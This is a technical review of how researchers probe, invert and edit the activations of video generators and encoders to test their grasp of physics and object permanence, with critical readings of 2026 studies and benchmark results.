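The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers run a model on clips for which they know the answer, record the activations at one layer, and average them over the clip to get a single list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here ŷ is the estimate, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers choose w and b to fit some of the clips and test the probe on the others, without changing the model. For a yes-or-no question, a positive ŷ means yes. For a quantity such as speed, the usual score is

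R² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

Testing on new clips matters because a probe often has more weights than training examples, and a linear probe can then usually fit any labels, including random ones. For example, Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained probes on 216 clips with 768 numbers for each. Different versions of a scene also have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set, or the probe may recognise the scene instead of the event.

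A probe can also succeed because the answer is easy to read from the input. Zhang (2026) checked for this in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* using IRIS, a world model trained on the Atari game Breakout. The table shows R² for two positions.

| Source of the numbers | Ball, left to right | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 |
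| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.999 |

The ball result is good evidence that IRIS computes something useful, but the paddle result is not, because a probe can find the paddle just as well from the pixels. Even for the ball, the part of IRIS that compresses each frame already scored 0.83, so the layers that predict the next frame added very little.

Untrained networks are a useful comparison because random weights scramble the input but preserve most of its information, which a flexible enough probe can unscramble. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained small models to predict how a world with two moving discs would look next. When they used a small neural network as the probe, untrained models scored within 0.03 of trained ones in all but one version of this world. A linear probe is preferable mainly because it does less of the unscrambling itself.

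### Running a video generator backward

A generator starts from noise, so there are no activations for a clip that somebody else made. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, obtained them by running the sampler in reverse:

1. The generator's own encoder compresses a labelled clip into a clean latent.
2. The sampler runs backward in 100 steps, turning the clean latent into the noise from which the generator would have produced it.
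3. At each step, software records the activations from every block of layers in the network.
4. For each block and step, the researchers train a linear probe on 60% of the clips to separate possible from impossible events, and test it on the other 40%.

The generators in this study learn a velocity v, the rate at which a noisy latent should change to become clean. Time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). One forward step of size Δ is

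Z(t + Δ) = Z(t) + Δ · v(Z(t), t)

To undo this step exactly, the software would need the velocity at Z(t), the very latent it is trying to find. Esmati and colleagues use the velocity at the later latent instead:

Z(t) ≈ Z(t + Δ) − Δ · v(Z(t + Δ), t + Δ)

Suppose the latent is a single number and the velocity always equals it. With 20 steps, the step size Δ is 0.05. A forward step from 1 gives 1.05, and the backward step gives 1.05 − 0.0525 = 0.9975, an error of 0.0025. With 100 steps, the error per step is 0.0001. That is 25 times smaller, but there are five times as many steps, so the total error falls by a factor of about five.

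Esmati and colleagues argue that adding random noise to the clean latent, though simpler, would put the network in states it would not pass through while generating that clip.

### What the probes could read

The researchers tested three generators on IntPhys and InfLevel, two sets of clips that pair possible events with impossible ones. In some of the impossible clips, an object changes shape or two solid objects pass through each other. Probes on the smallest generator, WAN-1.3B, classified 81.27% of clips correctly on average, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, which does not generate video.

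Probes on the generators' compressed input scored 50%, no better than guessing. The information must have been in the input, since the network had nothing else to work from, but a linear probe could read it only after the network had processed it. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports the same pattern for speed, direction, momentum and gravity in three generators. Direction, for example, became readable from the activations while it was still unreadable from the noisy input.

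Esmati and colleagues also used Kang and colleagues' simulated clips of a ball in flight. Probes recovered the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three generators. For starting speed, R² was 0.88 in WAN-1.3B and about 0.99 in the two larger models. The network receives a noisy version of the whole clip, so it doesn't have to predict either quantity. These results show that the activations contain more than general information about whether a clip looks normal.

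Performance was much worse on IntPhys 2, which has photorealistic scenes and moving cameras. Every generator and encoder scored between about 55% and 68%. Footage from a robot or car resembles these scenes more than the simpler ones, so 81% is probably too optimistic an estimate for practical use.

### Fewer steps and corrupted layers

When Esmati and colleagues ran WAN-1.3B's sampler backward in 20 steps instead of 100, probe accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57, but the video lost only a little quality when they ran the sampler forward again from the recovered noise. Using 40 steps restored most of the probe accuracy. Keeping 20 steps but computing each one more accurately restored part of it.

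They conclude that the physical information lies in the exact path from noise to video. A more cautious reading is that errors in the intermediate latents affect the probes but barely change the finished picture. Either way, a team can't check an inversion by watching the reconstructed clip. Many interactive generators take only a few large denoising steps, so a probe that works on a slow generator needs to be retested on a distilled version.

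The researchers also looked for the blocks that matter most to the output. They regenerated 180 clips of possible events from their recovered noise, corrupting one block at a time:

corrupted h = h + 0.5 · s · n

Here, s is the typical spread of the activations and n is random noise. They then ran each new video backward and measured how much this raised the probe's impossibility score.

In WAN-1.3B, the probes worked best at block 22 of 30, but corruption had the largest effect in the first nine blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5. In CogVideoX-2B, corruption had the largest effect in the first few blocks. In LTX-2B, it had more effect in early and late blocks than in the middle ones. An engineer who edits the block where probes work best may therefore not be editing the most influential one.

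This experiment doesn't show which blocks handle physics. Noise in an early block passes through every later one, so it may damage the video more, and the probe may rate any badly damaged video as impossible. To separate disrupted physics from general damage, the researchers would need to compare corruptions that harm picture quality equally.

### Do the models "know more than they show"?

Esmati and colleagues, whose study is subtitled "When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show", write that the activations contain a clear signal of plausibility even when the generators' output breaks the same physical laws. Output benchmarks do show that generators make physical errors. But nearly all the clips in the probing experiments came from benchmarks, and the only generated ones were the regenerated clips in the corruption test.

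The evidence therefore shows that a generator's activations can distinguish possible from impossible events in clips it didn't generate, but not what the activations contain when the generator itself makes a mistake. If WAN generates a ball that passes through a wall, the probe might rate the event as impossible, which would support the subtitle. Or the probe might rate it as normal, because the same faulty computation produced both the video and the activations.

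Testing this would be fairly simple. Researchers could generate many clips, recording the activations as the generator runs so that no inversion is needed, and then have people label the physical errors. If a probe trained on benchmark clips gave the faulty clips worse scores than sound clips of similar visual quality, the generator would have contained information that its output didn't reflect.

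Even with a positive result, the probe might not be a useful alarm. If it kept its 81% accuracy on both faulty and sound generated clips, and 5% of generated clips contained a serious error, fewer than a fifth of its warnings would be correct. Like the reporter in ELK, a probe trained on events that people can label may also fail on events they can't.

### Speed and direction in video encoders

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined where physical quantities first become readable. They studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which are encoders and don't generate finished video in these tests. For one set of probes, they rendered 392 short clips of a rolling ball, one for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points.

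Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the model. At the same depth, probes began to separate possible from impossible events. The researchers call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Before it, the activations for each small patch of the picture contain only fragments of information about direction. After it, a probe can often read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the picture also works on the other half.

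To test what this change depends on, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches and moments in these layers. In the mildest test that blocked both, R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy at telling possible from impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy at recognising objects in still images barely changed (33.7% to 33.1%). This is good evidence that the first two abilities depend on local processing of movement.

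However, they don't seem to depend on the same numbers. The directions in activation space that probes used for motion and for possibility were nearly at right angles, and overlapped no more than random directions would. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against an internal physics engine that works out each object's motion once and reuses it for every task. That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the measurement, because an earlier layer could have used information about motion to work out whether an event was possible.

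Esmati and colleagues call their results consistent with this zone, but the match is loose because their best blocks were roughly 60–75% of the way through the generators. They also compare WAN with V-JEPA 2 by averaging accuracy over all layers. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's accuracy was near 50% in its early layers and 85–95% in its better ones. A model that scored 50% in a third of its layers and 85% in the rest would average 73%, close to the 71.36% reported for V-JEPA 2. WAN's best block reached 88.9%, so the two models may differ much less at their best than on average.

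*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* tested whether a planner can use the information in an encoder's activations by attaching an identical predictor and planner to several encoders. The planner completed nearly all of its simulated tasks with the V-JEPA encoders but failed most of them with the others. The study also found that using software to hide much of a clip can remove the useful information from the activations while barely changing them. One encoder's activations had a similarity above 0.98 to those from the full clips, but a probe could identify the action in only 2.7% of clips.

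### Editing the activations

Suppose two numbers in a layer, h₁ and h₂, both equal a ball's position in every clip, but later layers use only h₁. A probe that reads h₂ would predict the position perfectly. If an engineer changed h₂, the probe's prediction would change but the video would stay the same.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to favour directions that a model doesn't use. To find out whether a model uses a direction v of length 1, its researchers take the activations from two inputs and exchange only the part that lies along v:

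new h = h + ((h_other − h) · v) v

If the model uses v, its prediction should move toward the one it makes for the other input. In one test, a language model predicts the decade in which a person was born.

Studies of video models have not always met this standard. Alam added a probe's own weights to the activations of VideoMAE, in the form αw/‖w‖, and then used the same probe to check whether the model's judgement of plausibility had changed. But the change in the probe's score is

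w · (h + αw/‖w‖) + b − (w · h + b) = α‖w‖

so the score has to rise, whatever w represents. Alam also reports that edits in layers 6 to 11 had no effect and concludes that the physics is located earlier. The probe was in layer 5, which finishes before those layers begin, so an edit there could not have affected it. The model generated no video in this experiment.

Joseph and colleagues used a better check when they changed the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2's activations. They built the edit from one set of clips and measured its effect with a new probe trained on other clips. On average, the new probe's reading was 82.9° from the target direction before the edit and 11.9° after it. They had to edit 20 pairs of probe directions to get this result, and editing one pair did little. The edit clearly changed more than one probe's reading, but the researchers didn't test whether it changed V-JEPA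 2's predictions of what will happen next.

Zhang pushed IRIS's activations along probe directions and measured how much the predicted next frame changed. Larger pushes changed it more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but larger pushes in almost any direction would probably change the prediction more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also counts any change in the prediction, so it doesn't show that the ball moved to the intended place.

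Brodjian and colleagues compared the edited prediction with the correct one in models trained on Othello moves and on Rayworld. Rayworld is their world of two moving discs, in which each frame is a single row of pixels. In Othello, they flipped the colour of one piece and checked whether the predicted legal moves changed to match. In Rayworld, they moved one disc and checked the predicted next frame. A score of −1 means the prediction matched the original scene, and +1 means it matched the edited one.

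| Model | How well a linear probe read the state | Edit along the linear probe | Edit along a neural-network probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Rayworld, 128 pixels | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 pixels | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

The probes worked well on the activations of all four models, but using them to edit the activations worked only in ordinary Othello. After an edit in Rayworld, the linear probe's output could match the new position exactly while the predicted frame still showed the disc in its old position.

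The last column shows that the Rayworld models could still be controlled with an inverse map, a network that learns to produce a full set of activations from a description of the scene. Its output replaces the activations in one layer. Brodjian and colleagues think this works in Rayworld by supplying a rough version of the next frame, because the model predicts the next frame directly from recent ones without working out where the discs are in two dimensions.

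A change in training supports their explanation. When they rendered each frame from a new viewpoint that the model couldn't know in advance, a record of the last picture was no longer enough. The 8-pixel model's two scores for edits along the probes rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and from −0.07 to +0.42. These models have only about 25 million parameters, but the result suggests that varied camera movement in training may make a video model easier to control.

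*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (2026) tests whether editing a video model's activations changes the motion in the finished video. It warns that changing selected directions can give misleading evidence about cause and effect.

Researchers can also remove information instead of changing it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that such an edit must leave unrelated information intact. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, therefore compared removing directions linked to contact with removing random or mismatched ones. The clearest effect was on predictions around the moment of a collision. Their models receive object positions rather than pictures, so the method is still unproven on video.

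### Corrections that have to last

In a simulator, a correction to one frame is useful only if it persists in later frames. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of three world models once during a rollout and tracked the next eight frames. As a benchmark, they replaced the activations with those the model computes from the real observation at that moment. This improved the later frames in all nine combinations of model and task, so a lasting correction was possible in each.

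Methods that had to estimate the correction did much worse. With the diffusion model DIAMOND on the game Crafter, the replacement raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points in the edited frame and by an average of 10.8 points over the next eight. An edit calculated from a probe raised it by 0.9 and 0.2 points, respectively. The best of the ten methods tested beat the replacement in only one of the nine combinations. The replacement isn't practical, though, because it needs the real observation that the simulator is supposed to predict.

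How a correction carries over to later frames depends on the model. DIAMOND passes it on through the newest generated frame, so a correction that doesn't show up in that frame is soon lost. DreamerV3 passes it on through its internal memory, and STORM uses both. Yao and colleagues trained one method on both the corrected frame and the frames after it, which helped on some tasks.

### Prediction error as surprise

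Some researchers use a model's own prediction error to detect impossible events, which avoids training a probe. V-JEPA predicts the latent of the coming frames, and software compares the prediction with the latent of what actually appears:

surprise = distance(predicted latent, observed latent)

An impossible event should be harder to predict, so *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) chooses between generated clips by rewarding those that closely match V-JEPA's prediction.

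Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether the error really depends on physics. They rendered a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the sphere either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling:

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
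| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

Averaged over 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything blocked it. A test that used only the opening would have made the error look like a good detector of impossible events.

Hristov and colleagues then chose a cutoff using separate scenes and applied it to the new ones. It classified 53.9% of clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every case in which the sphere landed normally on the platform.

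The error also depended on appearance. In another set of videos, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, while repeating a single frame, so that nothing moved, raised it on average. In three models that take actions as input, wrong actions increased the error, as they should, but so did a change of colour.

A separate experiment shows why the information readable from a model's activations and the model's surprise need separate tests. Linear probes on V-JEPA 2 identified impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, so its activations contained at least a little of the relevant information. The falling-sphere test used a larger number of controlled clips and found that prediction error could still rank events in the wrong order. The probes identified changes in the clips' appearance 97.7% of the time.

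*PhysForce* (2026) defends V-JEPA's prediction error as a reward for training video generators. It cites studies in which such rewards improved scores on Physics-IQ and made videos look more plausible to people. Its own method counts errors only in regions where something relevant changes, and excludes clips that are static, too chaotic or visually degraded. These precautions address some of the problems Hristov and colleagues found, but they might not help with the sphere, because it is the part of the scene that changes.

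Both sets of results can be right. The error may be lower for more physically accurate videos on average over many ordinary scenes, but still fail consistently as a measure of physics for a particular kind of event, such as an object coming to rest. Hristov and colleagues tested only one family of simple scenes, so their results don't show how common such failures are. But training a generator to reduce this error would discourage physically correct stops, and an average score over many scenes could hide that.

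## What video models retain about things out of view

When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a safe driver still expects them to step out. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that lidar and radar can't detect about 30% of the road users in the nuScenes driving dataset at any given moment. SparseDrive, which plans a car's path directly from camera images, scored 0 out of 1 for locating these hidden road users. Papais and colleagues added a mechanism that carries each road user forward in time, and trained the system on hidden road users too. The score rose to 0.249, and the average error of the planned path fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres.

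The zero was almost inevitable because the standard training labels leave out anyone the sensors can't detect. For the new labels, Papais and colleagues filled in the hidden positions by assuming smooth movement, so the test doesn't cover a pedestrian who suddenly turns back behind the van.

A video model may retain some facts about the pedestrian and lose others:

| Fact to retain | Correct clip | Failure |
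|---|---|---|
| Existence | Someone comes out from behind the van | Nobody comes out |
| Location | The person has kept walking and comes out at the front | The person is still where the van first hid them |
| Hidden change | The umbrella they were opening is now open | The umbrella is still half open |

A hidden object's location is harder to track when something else carries the object. In one task from *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places. To show the right object in each box when the boxes open, a model has to infer each object's position from its box's movement.

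### Processes that stop when nobody is looking

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduces StEvo-Bench, a set of 225 tasks that test whether video models continue a process while it is out of view. Each task starts a process, such as water filling a glass or a match burning, and interrupts the view partway through. For ordinary video generators, the prompt asks for an object to block the view or for the lights to go out. For models with camera controls, the camera turns away and back. Gemini 3.1 Pro first checks that the process started and that the interruption hid it. It then judges whether the process advanced while hidden, whether the physics was plausible and whether the scene stayed consistent. A clip succeeds only if it passes all three of these judgments.

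| Model | Interruption | Process advanced | Plausible physics | Consistent scene | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Blocked view or darkness | 17.4% | 82.6% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | Blocked view or darkness | 13.1% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | Blocked view or darkness | 7.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Blocked view or darkness | 4.1% | 42.1% | 59.1% | 0.9% |
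| CogVideoX 1.5 | Blocked view or darkness | 1.4% | 68.5% | 67.1% | 0.5% |
| Genie 3 | Camera turns away | 2.9% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| HY-WorldPlay | Camera turns away | 0.0% | 72.2% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-World | Camera turns away | 3.4% | 40.7% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| GEN3C | Camera turns away | 0.0% | 30.6% | 82.4% | 0.0% |

The models failed most often by letting the process stall. An air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the lights went out. Sometimes the object changed, as when a rectangular sponge was round when it reappeared. Ma's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a web page about the benchmark, includes an example in which a cup is filling until a cereal box passes in front of it, and is empty afterwards.

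Models with camera controls usually froze the whole scene. HY-WorldPlay could therefore score 88.2% for consistency without advancing a single process. When these models did keep a process going, they often didn't follow the camera command. In one clip, the user kept steering right while a rocket took off, but the view tilted up to follow the rocket. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because much of the footage with elaborate camera movement comes from static 3D scenes. They also tried VMem, a model with a separate memory of past views. It reproduced the first frame accurately, which is wrong if the scene should have changed.

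Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro can show many of these processes when they stay in full view. With an interruption, the share of their clips in which the process advanced fell from 84.6% to 17.4%, and the success rate fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. The interrupted figures are slightly above the two models' averages in the table, so this comparison may have used only some of the tasks, but the drop is far larger than that discrepancy. Part of the drop may come from the longer prompt, which also asks for something to arrive, cover the object and leave. A fairer control would have the cereal box pass beside the cup without hiding it.

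The percentages are also rough. Gemini agreed with a human annotator 79.5% of the time on whether a process had advanced, and the annotators agreed with one another 74.7% of the time.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, separated changes of location from changes on the spot, such as an object being folded or tipped over. They generated 9,600 clips with 23 models, but the object left the view and returned clearly enough to judge in only 2,073. Objects typically returned in the state they were in when they left the view. Events that moved an object raised the average score for its state on return by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changes on the spot lowered it by 0.068. Even when the object stayed in full view, changes on the spot lowered the score for its position by 0.114, so hiding the object doesn't account for all of the difficulty.

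A short memory window can't fully explain these failures either. *World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 77-frame clips, short enough to generate in one pass with every frame available. Existing models still lost objects, froze them or brought them back in the wrong state.

### Predicting what is inside a hidden region

If the pedestrian never comes out from behind the van, the clip doesn't show whether the model lost the information or kept it and failed to use it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, investigated this in V-JEPA 2, whose predictor estimates the latents of any region missing from the encoder's input. The test works as follows:

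1. The researchers render two versions of a clip in which a ball rolls along a row. The versions are identical up to a chosen moment, when the ball either continues or vanishes. After that, they differ only inside the strip along the ball's path.
2. Software removes the strip from that moment on, so the encoder receives the same input for both versions.
3. The predictor estimates the latents of the missing strip.
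4. The encoder also processes each complete version. This gives the latents the strip should have with the ball present and with it absent.
5. Software checks which of the two is closer to the prediction.

The comparison can be written as

e = (distance to absent − distance to present) / (distance between present and absent)

If e is above zero, the scene counts as "present". The score is the share of 60 scenes that count as present, so it isn't a probability calculated by the model. This table gives the results for ViT-H, the middle of three model sizes:

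| Hidden object | First hidden step | After 0.27 s | After 0.53 s | After 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Control for the moving ball, with no ball ever shown | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Ball inside a moving box, when the box opens | – | – | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The moving ball's score fell from 0.92 to 0.00 in one step of two frames. The largest model did little better, with a drop from 0.98 to 0.17. Even for the stationary ball, ViT-H did worse than copying the latents from the last view, which would have scored 0.98 after 1.07 seconds.

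Despite the fall to zero, the predictor kept some information about the ball, but too little for its output to resemble a scene that contains one. The average value of e moved only from +0.014 to −0.030, a small shift that crossed the dividing line in nearly every scene. Xie and Alanwar also measured where the prediction lay on a line from absent (0) to present (1). After 0.53 seconds it was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball.

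### Available but not carried forward

A linear probe on the encoder's latents detected the ball with 100% accuracy. But the encoder was processing complete clips, in which the ball is visible, so this shows only that it can represent such a ball. The results with the box are better evidence that it retains hidden information. For 3.5 seconds after a box had closed over the ball and moved on, a probe on the encoder's latents for the box identified what was inside with 91–100% accuracy. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it can use the frames from before the box closed.

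The predictor had access to the same stretch of video, but when the researchers applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output at the moment the box opened, the probe detected a ball in 2% of scenes after a 0.53-second delay and in none after longer delays. An engineer who probed only the encoder might therefore conclude that the model retains information about what is in the box, even though a planner that relied on the predictions would treat the box as empty.

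The result depends on how much of the picture the predictor receives. V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90% of each clip hidden, but the main test hides only a strip. When the researchers also hid 90% of the surroundings, ViT-H kept the moving ball for about 1.1 seconds, while the other two model sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. The researchers suggest that when the surroundings are visible, the predictor fills the gap from neighbouring areas in the same frame and makes little use of earlier frames. The scenes were all simple and synthetic, and the tests didn't include V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that takes robot actions as input.

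### Training a model to expect hidden objects

More training can change what the predictor does with a hidden ball. Xie and Alanwar continued training ViT-L, the smallest model, on natural video in several ways. They then added a third possibility to the test, in which the ball stops where it was last visible. The table shows which of the three possibilities the prediction was closest to after 0.8 seconds.

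| Further training of ViT-L | Ball still moving | Ball stopped | Ball gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Robot and first-person video, same region hidden throughout each clip | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| The same, second training run | 27% | 57% | 17% |
| Internet-style video, same region hidden throughout | 72% | 17% | 12% |
| Robot and first-person video plus some synthetic boxes, some regions hidden only from partway through | 10% | 82% | 8% |

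The last model learned to predict that the ball still exists, but it usually predicted the wrong location. A self-driving car with this fault would predict that a pedestrian who walked behind a van will reappear at the point where they disappeared.

An autoregressive version of Cosmos was also better at tracking an object's existence than its location. It predicted that a ball would be in a box in 87% of scenes where the box had stayed still for 2.1 seconds, but in only 23% of scenes where the box had moved. These figures compare each scene with one in which the ball had rolled out of the picture.

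For boxes, 3,000 training steps on synthetic examples raised ViT-H's score from at most 0.17 to 1.00, while the score for boxes that had never held a ball stayed at zero. The test and training scenes came from the same rendering software, but the score was still 0.85–0.97 when the backgrounds came from natural video. However, when the last frames of a rolling-ball clip showed that the ball had gone, the retrained predictor still filled most of the earlier gap with a ball.

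Zhang and colleagues trained a full video generator on 1.5 million synthetic clips of hidden and colliding objects. In blind comparisons by 20 people, it ranked first among the four models that continue a given video. It was rated 44 points below two commercial systems of another type, so it would win about 44% of direct comparisons with them. The same 150 programs produced the training clips and the test, so the ranking doesn't show how well the skill transfers to unfamiliar scenes.

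### Supplying the missing evidence

*HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives V-JEPA 2's predictor access to information from earlier frames. It adds 3 million trainable parameters and leaves the original encoder and predictor unchanged. HERA condenses the earlier frames into 196 tokens, nearly half of them from the beginning of the clip. Twelve additional tokens read from these at two points inside the predictor, and the predictor's ordinary attention then passes on what they contain. Another eight tokens provide working space for combining old and new information.

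Yuan and colleagues tested HERA on the 506 pairs of possible and impossible videos in IntPhys 2, counting a pair as correct if the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible video. With HERA, accuracy rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, or from 266 pairs to 275. Random guessing would get at least 275 pairs right about 3% of the time. Versions that added stored history without HERA's separate reading and working tokens gained one to five pairs, so HERA's lead over them is only four to eight pairs.

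HERA did better with fixed cameras, gaining 17 of 208 pairs. That is more than its gain over the whole test, which suggests that it got worse with moving cameras, the usual situation for a robot or car. The calculation is approximate because the researchers chose the best length of past video separately for each group.

Prediction error is also an indirect measure of memory. It can be higher for a possible event than for an impossible one, as it was with Hristov and colleagues' falling sphere. The predictor that Xie and Alanwar trained to expect a ball in the box scored only 51.2–54.2% on IntPhys 2, about the same as before training. Running their paired scenes through HERA would test more directly whether the stored evidence affects the prediction.

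Choi and colleagues avoid having to remember hidden objects by keeping them in a panorama. Their model generates this low-resolution 360-degree video alongside the agent's view, and the two exchange information at every time step. A car that leaves the agent's view continues to move in the panorama. In simulated street scenes, a score for how well hidden movement matched the intended movement rose from 0.387 to 0.531 with the panorama, but the share of objects that left and returned as they should fell from 67% to 58%. With two panoramas from different positions, that share rose to 72%.

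An extra panoramic camera across the street would keep the pedestrian behind the van in view, but one centred on the car would lose them, just as the car's own cameras do. No camera would show a ball in a closed box, so the model would still have to infer it from earlier frames.
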